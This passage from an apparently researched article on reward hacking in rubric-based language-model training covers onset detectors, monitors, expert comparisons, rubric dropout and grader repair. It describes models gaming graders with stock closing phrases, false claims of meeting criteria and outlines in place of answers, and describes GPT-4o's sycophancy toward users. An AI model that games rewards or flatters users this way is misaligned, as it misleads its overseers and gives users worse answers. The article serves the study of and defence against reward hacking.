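Longer answers do not seem to explain the result either. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, but the gap kept closing until the end only with the strong grader.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in a training log. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and training scores at each step, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes hypotheses about what shortcut the model has learned, and writes code to measure how common that shortcut is at different steps. It then searches the steps where the shortcut spreads and reports an onset with its evidence, or raises no alarm if no hypothesis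 holds up.

In one HealthBench run, for example, the agent noticed that more and more answers ended by telling the user to "feel free" to ask further questions. It tracked the phrase across the run and put the onset at step 91, the same step as the reference onset.

The test compared several detectors with the reference onsets of six runs. The first error column gives each detector's total distance from those onsets. The second counts only the distance outside the range of onsets that different thresholds gave.

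| Detector | Total error | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, best version | 120 steps | 11 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent with the same language model | 198 steps | 80 steps | 0 |
| General coding agents with three Claude models | 269–420 steps | 86–329 steps | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 steps in three runs | 172 steps | 3 |
| Step-by-step monitor that also saw scores | 300 steps in three runs | 255 steps | 3 |

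The agent did better than its total error of 120 steps suggests, because 82 of those steps came from the rigid-format run, in which the thresholds themselves gave onsets 142 steps apart. Its error on the other five runs totalled 38 steps, compared with 158 for the coding agent that used the same language model, so the specialised tools and search procedure seem to have helped.

The monitors examined three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. They missed all three HealthBench runs, probably because a polite closing line looks harmless until you see that nearly every answer has one. The agent is affordable, at about 5 cents per run.

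The agent's search can still go badly wrong. In a development trial with a different language model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. CHERRL also had two settings in which hacking never appeared, which would have been natural controls. The agent also had the complete log, including late answers in which the shortcut was obvious. A team using it at step 120 would have only the first faint signs of hacking.

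### Outliers in a reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an earlier proposal, the Cluster Separation Index, in *InfoRM*. Their reward model, also called InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding much of the rest. GPT-4 labelled some answers as overoptimised because they were repetitive, off-topic or too cautious. Most of these lay far from the starting model's answers in the compressed space.

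To compute the index, one groups the current model's answers into clusters and measures the distance *d* from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. Each distance is then multiplied by the number of answers in its cluster:

$$\text{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

With 90 answers at a distance of 0.2 and 10 at a distance of 3, the index is 48. If the distant cluster grows to 40 answers and the other shrinks to 60, the index rises to 132.

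The stopping rule proposed by Miao and colleagues divides the latest change in the index by the average of all earlier changes and stops training if the result exceeds 10. This would catch a sudden jump, such as the one they saw between steps 600 and 700 of one run. But an index that rose by 5 at every evaluation would always give a ratio of 1 and never trigger a stop. They reported no results from any run that the rule had stopped.

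An overlapping team replaced the index in 2025. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures the share of answers that differ so much from the starting model's that the difference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The early stopping that beat a KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the reference judge, used this statistic. No independent group appears to have tested either measure as a stopping signal.

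Using these outlier measures for rubric training would take extra work, because a team would first have to train an InfoRM model on human preferences. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to overoptimised answers. Answers can also move away from the starting model's without getting worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, answers nearly tripled in length while the panel's score improved, so an outlier measure might have raised a false alarm.

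### Using cheap signals to decide when experts should grade

The evidence is too thin to justify ending a run based on any of these signals, but a team could reasonably use them to decide when to pay for expert grades. The team could calculate the self-internalization gap and a held-out judge's score at every checkpoint, and pause the run when either has gone several checkpoints without a new best. The gap depends on the model's own probabilities and the score depends on a judge, so they have different weaknesses. But both rely on the rubric, so neither would reveal a problem that the rubric leaves out. The log-reading agent could run alongside them and describe any shortcut it finds. Experts should still grade a random sample of answers without knowing what the agent found.

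The signals can also narrow down which checkpoints to grade. If the self-internalization gap peaks at step 250, and that estimate may be off by 100 steps, experts could grade steps 150, 250 and 350. Grading 436 shared prompts at each of these checkpoints takes about 109 hours, compared with 690 hours for all 19 checkpoints of a 475-step run. The team then uses the expert scores to decide whether to continue training. It would still need to schedule a few expert comparisons in advance.

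No published run appears to have used cheap signals to decide when to call in experts, so nobody knows how often they would miss a decline that experts can see. A team could find out on a finished run by having experts grade five saved checkpoints, which would take about 182 hours. It could then replay the signals, using only the data available at each step, and note when each would have paused the run. Runs in which the expert score never fell are also useful, because they show how often the signals raise false alarms.

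## Can agreement stay high while the model gets worse?

Expert scores, reference judges and the self-internalization gap all depend on the rubric, so they can all miss a problem that the rubric leaves out. In the earlier nursemaid's elbow example, the four criteria cover the usual age range, the peak age, rarity after age 5 and lax ligaments. Suppose an early answer meets two of them, a late answer meets all four, and the grader and the expert agree on every verdict. The gap is zero for both answers, and the expert score rises from 0.50 to 1.00. But the late answer is also three times as long and falsely says that the injury usually needs surgery, a claim that no criterion covers. A rule based on agreement or the gap would let training continue, and a team choosing by expert score would release the worse checkpoint.

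### The same judges with and without the rubric

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, every rubric measure looked good. The grader's score and the reference panel's score rose together, and the exploitation rate stayed flat. The researchers then had the panel's three AI models judge the last checkpoint's answers against the starting model's on 500 prompts. These judges preferred the last checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

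Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. The trained checkpoint won with the rubric but lost without it on 304 of these prompts, and the opposite happened on 8.

The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The changes here come from unrounded ratings.

| Quality | Starting model | Last checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
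| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Answers also nearly tripled in length over the run. The stronger grader limited the decline but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak grader and 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points.

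No experts took part, and the "rubric-free" judges did receive guidance. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and said that an answer with many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer answer could score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were true. Some of the preference for the starting model may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

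*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine with a different model, though its training rubrics came from the same collection, RubricHub. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't cause this problem in every domain.

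### Why a correct grader can reward worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers mainly for what they include. They had an AI model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Fault criteria, which penalise faults such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Because fault criteria carried so little weight, a 20-point fall in the share met would have lowered the total score by only 1.7 points.

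The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. These answers seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they made more claims.

HealthBench provides weaker support than its agreement rate suggests. Its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on faults, and judgments with and without a rubric agreed on 58.5% of its prompts, compared with 27.8% for the original rubrics. But the trained model's overall rating also fell less on HealthBench questions, by only 0.24 points. The HealthBench rubrics cannot explain that smaller fall, because the model did not train on them and the rubric-free judges did not see them.

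*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points in a weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for missing what matters most. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

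They also retrained the model with the same criteria but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. On the physicians' separate criteria, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the score rose from 26.0 to 34.9, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Keeping the ordinary sum but adding one criterion, which checks whether the response answers the question and suits the person asking, raised the score to 34.2. That criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so the gain is not surprising, but it suggests that missing criteria matter too. Whether the problem is how points are added or which criteria are missing, a grader and an expert who apply the same rubric and add the points the same way can agree that a worse answer is better.

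A team can look for such weaknesses before training by deliberately damaging good answers. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for testing rubric graders, reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of answers and pads them with off-topic text. If experts who follow the rubric give the padded answers full marks, the problem is in the rubric, and a better grader will not fix it.

### The GPT-4o release

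OpenAI faced a similar conflict between good scores and experts' general impressions when deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the update's results generally looked good in offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, though the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no release test for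 sycophancy.

The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its early assessment, several changes to the model had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

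In the fuller account, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models before release. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake had been to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' "vibe checks".

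The testers' general impressions contained a warning that did not show up in the company's scores. But this is a single case that became known because it went wrong, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The case also did not involve measuring agreement between a rubric grader and experts, so it cannot show how often such measurements miss a decline.

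The case also shows that it matters whose overall preference a team asks for. OpenAI's A/B tests can include side-by-side comparisons by users, and users liked this update. Users may enjoy flattery that a specialist would consider harmful.

### Comparing finalists with the starting model

Before shipping a checkpoint, a team should therefore have experts compare it with the starting model without using the rubric. For each new prompt, an expert reads one answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one overall. The expert also gives a short written reason, which helps the team see what the rubric missed. The comparison uses the starting model because it has not yet learned to satisfy the rubric. If experts prefer the starting model's answers, training has probably made the model worse overall, even if the rubric score has risen a lot.

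The number of comparisons needed depends on how clear the preference is. These figures assume one comparison per prompt, no ties, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| Share of comparisons the finalist truly wins | Comparisons needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 | 65 hours |
| 60% | About 194 | 16 hours |
| 70% | About 47 | 4 hours |

With two or three finalists, experts can compare each one with the starting model, then compare the ones that beat it with each other. If every finalist loses to the starting model, the team can test an earlier checkpoint or keep the starting model.

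The study by Goel and colleagues, in which experts preferred the trained model's research plans for 70% of goals, is close to this design. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison. The trained model's plans won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, partly because they were more complex. The experts marked 79.8% of rubric criteria as met for the trained model and 73.8% for the starting model, so the rubric scores did not reflect these weaknesses.

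Goel and colleagues penalised plans longer than 750 words and chose the checkpoint at step 100, before a stronger AI judge's scores began to diverge from the grader's at about step 120. Either choice may have helped the trained model win overall, but experts did not evaluate their effects separately. A length limit is not always enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length made medical answers 42% shorter but raised their score on the physicians' criteria by only about a point.

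### Noise and bias in overall judgments

Rubric scores can be even noisier than overall preferences. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted a model to write versions at three quality levels. For each task, a lawyer either scored the versions with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

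In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores ranked the versions in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7 minutes. On about three-quarters of individual criteria, versions of different quality got the same marks, so the rubric scores did not capture much of the intended difference. That difference was subtle, since GPT-5.4 picked the better of two neighbouring quality levels only 67% to 69% of the time.

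The lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66.2% of the time. Random errors like these pull the result towards an even split but do not reverse it. If the finalist is better on 80% of prompts and experts choose the worse answer a third of the time, they will prefer the finalist in about 60% of comparisons. The team can compensate by collecting more comparisons.

Experts may favour long answers, and collecting more comparisons would not remove such a bias. In *JudgmentBench*, the better versions were usually longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which they had reversed which version was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it. That would leave about 6 percentage points of the original 17-point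 advantage. The lawyers were not necessarily biased, though, because careful legal work may need more words.

AI judges have similar weaknesses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer from a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. Four open models changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately. The study did not test experts, but its results are a reason not to leave the final comparison to an AI judge alone. Experts could also rate each answer separately for overall quality before choosing between them, so the team can check whether the two methods agree.

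Rubric training often makes answers longer, so a preference for length would usually favour the finalist. If the finalist still loses, that preference cannot explain the loss. If it wins, the team should check whether it also wins when the two answers are about the same length.

Judges can also disagree about what makes an answer better overall. On science questions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of the pairs with a clear winner, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to completeness. Experts could disagree in the same way, so a team should tell them who will read the answers and for what purpose. The team should also use the experts' written reasons to find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how much detail the reader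 needs.

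## When is it better to change the training than to stop it?

When experts confirm that a model has got worse, the team can end training and ship an earlier checkpoint. It can also repair the grader or the rubric and resume training from a saved checkpoint, or restart from the original model with a different reward. Both of these take more work, so the new run's best checkpoint should be better than the old run's best. If it isn't, the team has gained little, even if the new run's final checkpoint is much better than the old run's final one.

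### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues proposed in August 2026, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. Let *m* be 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out. The reward is then

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Dropout always keeps at least three criteria. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra grading. Evaluation uses every criterion.

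All 16 answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares these answers with each other. The comparison would make no sense if one answer had to state the right dose and another only had to be well organised. The next training step uses a new random selection of criteria.

A trick that satisfies a single criterion gets no reward when that criterion is dropped. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 10 weighted points on one criterion, and another beats the average by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an average advantage of 5 points. But the first answer's advantage is either 10 or 0, a standard deviation of 5, while the second's standard deviation is 1.6. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow the learning of narrow tricks more than that of broad improvements. Yang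 and colleagues treat this argument as intuition, not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout would do little to slow the learning of a template that satisfies many criteria at once.

Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with a 50% chance removes the requirement entirely only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which removes the requirement 50% of the time.

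### Late averages and peaks

Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without dropout. The scores here come from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Model and benchmark | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 50% dropout | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
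| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 57.4 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 26.2 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 43.7 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 37.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropout raised the late average by 2.0 points on HealthBench-Hard (before rounding) and 7.0 on ResearchQA, but it raised the peaks by only 0.3 and 2.3 points. Across all six rows, dropout added an average of 2.9 points late in training and about 1 point at the peak, so its benefit shrinks by roughly two-thirds if the team picks the best checkpoint from each run. In every row, the best checkpoint without dropout also scored higher than the late average with dropout.

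Each peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so chance has probably inflated it. The inflation may be slightly larger with dropout, because a flatter curve has more near-best checkpoints that could score highest by chance. A difference of 0.3 points is therefore not evidence of a better peak.

Variation between runs is a bigger worry, because almost every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with 50% dropout. The two runs had late averages of 26.2 and 23.1, about the same as without dropout.

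The more convincing benefit of dropout is that it gives a team more time to stop after the peak. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with it. If both declines were steady from step 200, the model would lose 3 points about 56 steps after the peak without dropout and 73 steps after it with dropout. Dropout also kept its advantage when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data. Dropout is an easy precaution for a team that can get only a few expert checks, but those checks remain necessary because scores still fell with it.

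The dropout rate had little effect on the best checkpoint's score, which ranged from 30.6 to 31.5 on HealthBench-Hard for rates from 20% to 60%. The average score late in training was highest at 50% dropout. At 60%, it fell below that of the no-dropout run, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

### Repairing the grader

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods such as dropout leave a rubric's defects in place, and recommends repairing those defects before training. A team that has already found an exploit can repair the defect that allowed it and test the repair on saved answers before running any training.

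In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues regraded a model whose answers often just claimed to satisfy the rubric, and its average score fell by roughly half. They told the grader to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

The new instructions accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the quotation checks lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404. Better instructions could therefore largely remove this weakness. The original grader had also become much less useful for training, because all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of groups, and the rubric score gave GRPO no way to tell them apart.

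Wang and colleagues did not train a model against the stricter grader, so we don't know whether the repair would last. A model might learn to write sentences that look like evidence when quoted. In a separate run, the researchers changed how they prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which led to a different exploit. The model first imitated answers from a larger model, but this time the researchers did not tell the larger model to maximise its rubric score. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model began to write outlines instead of answers. One outline about solid-state drives got full marks even though it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance instead of doing so itself. Stricter grading lowered that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

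*What Broke & Why* describes a similar problem with a reward that added points for good behaviour to points for a correct answer. At step 1302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the relative weights of the two only gives the model a different way to exploit the reward, and recommends rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is correct. A rubric could do the same by counting minor criteria only when the answer meets the essential ones.

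### Repairing the rubric during training

In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired rubrics while training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. For each prompt, an AI judge compared the model's highest-scoring answer with a trusted answer GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the model's answer exploited a criterion, the judge rewrote the criterion or added a prohibition, and any answer that broke the prohibition scored zero.

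In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the model wrote Python code. The judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. When the judge found no exploit, it turned the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a stricter criterion.

Gemini 3 Pro, the reference judge, compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate peaked near step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising at step 300 and reached 47%. Unlike dropout, CARE seems to have both raised the peak and limited the decline. Repairing exploits alone kept the win rate fairly stable but lower, so the continued improvement also depended on the stricter criteria.

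Repairing a rubric badly during training can be worse than leaving it fixed. On InfoBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 81.2 with the fixed rubric, 82.9 when exploits were repaired using GPT-4.1's answers as a trusted comparison, and 77.4 when they were repaired without those answers. People who checked the judge's decisions agreed with 99.1% of them when it had a trusted answer and 67.1% when it did not. The InfoBench scores come from the end of training, when the fixed-rubric model was already past its peak, so a well-chosen checkpoint from that run would probably score higher.

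Repairing the rubric is also the only option when the grader already applies it well but the answers still get worse, as happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader.

### Where to resume after a repair

The latest checkpoint can be a poor place to resume training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a language model. In each round, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied the gold reward, chose the better answer in each pair. They trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices, and then trained a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

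Retraining the proxy reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero after the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it still declined slightly but stayed positive even at large distances. Improvements became much smaller after the third round. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, so teams have a good reason to keep their old expert verdicts.

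The starting checkpoint made a large difference:

| Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original model from before reinforcement learning | Most reliable, with the least overoptimization |
| The previous round's final model | Overoptimized again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four |
| A blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Improved on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover |

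Wolf and colleagues say the continued models failed partly because their outputs had become too uniform for further training to improve them. They did not test starting from the previous round's best checkpoint, the obvious choice for a team with expert grades. That checkpoint has probably learned fewer exploits than the final one, but it may still have some. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, 39% of new credits were already false at the first checkpoint, long before the panel's score peaked. If the budget allows, it makes sense to try one run from the best checkpoint and another from the original model.

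Even a good repair may work only for a limited amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired rewards to train new agents from scratch, and most did well. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair. For the same reason, a language-model team should schedule new expert checks after a repair.

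### A short phase planned in advance

Some teams limit training on an unreliable reward from the start. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early example. To train its reasoning model on mathematics, code and logic, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules that could check the answers. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they were vulnerable to reward hacking and expensive to retrain.

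For general requests, DeepSeek used learned reward models, including one for helpfulness that it trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model. It applied these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek explained that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. It had seen the helpfulness reward rise while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell.

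Over the whole second stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. Large gains were therefore possible with a short phase, but DeepSeek does not report results for shorter or longer phases, so we can't tell whether 400 steps was the best choice. The rewards were also not rubric scores, and AI training has changed a lot since then.

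### When stopping is enough

Stopping is enough when the best checkpoint is already adequate for its intended use, for example when specialists will correct its drafts anyway. It is also sensible when the fault would take too much work to repair, perhaps because the false credits are spread over hundreds of unrelated criteria, or because experts dislike the answers for reasons they can't turn into a reliable criterion. Collecting new preferences also takes a lot of expert time, about 83 hours for one round of 1,000 comparisons, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, if each takes five minutes.

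If one fixable criterion or one kind of grading mistake causes most of the gap between the grader and the experts, stopping gives up capability that corrected training could still add. A better grader can raise peak performance, as the strong grader did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, where GPT-4.1 was the reference judge.

A team can look for such a fault by grouping the false credits by criterion and regrading saved answers with the proposed fix. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly passed 50, 150 and 250 of 1,000 criteria at checkpoints A, B and C. Suppose many of these criteria ask whether an answer is "well organised", and clearer grading instructions remove 30, 90 and 170 of the false credits.

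| Checkpoint | Original grader score | Repaired grader score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| B | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| C | 72% | 55% | 48% |

The repair reduces C's gap from 24 points to 7, and the grader now ranks B first, as the experts do. This requires no new expert grades if the team kept the old ones. The team should also test the repair on answers it did not use in the design.

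If the repair passes, the team can train a new run for a limited number of steps and have experts compare its best checkpoint with B on new prompts. B remains the checkpoint to ship until the experts prefer the new one.
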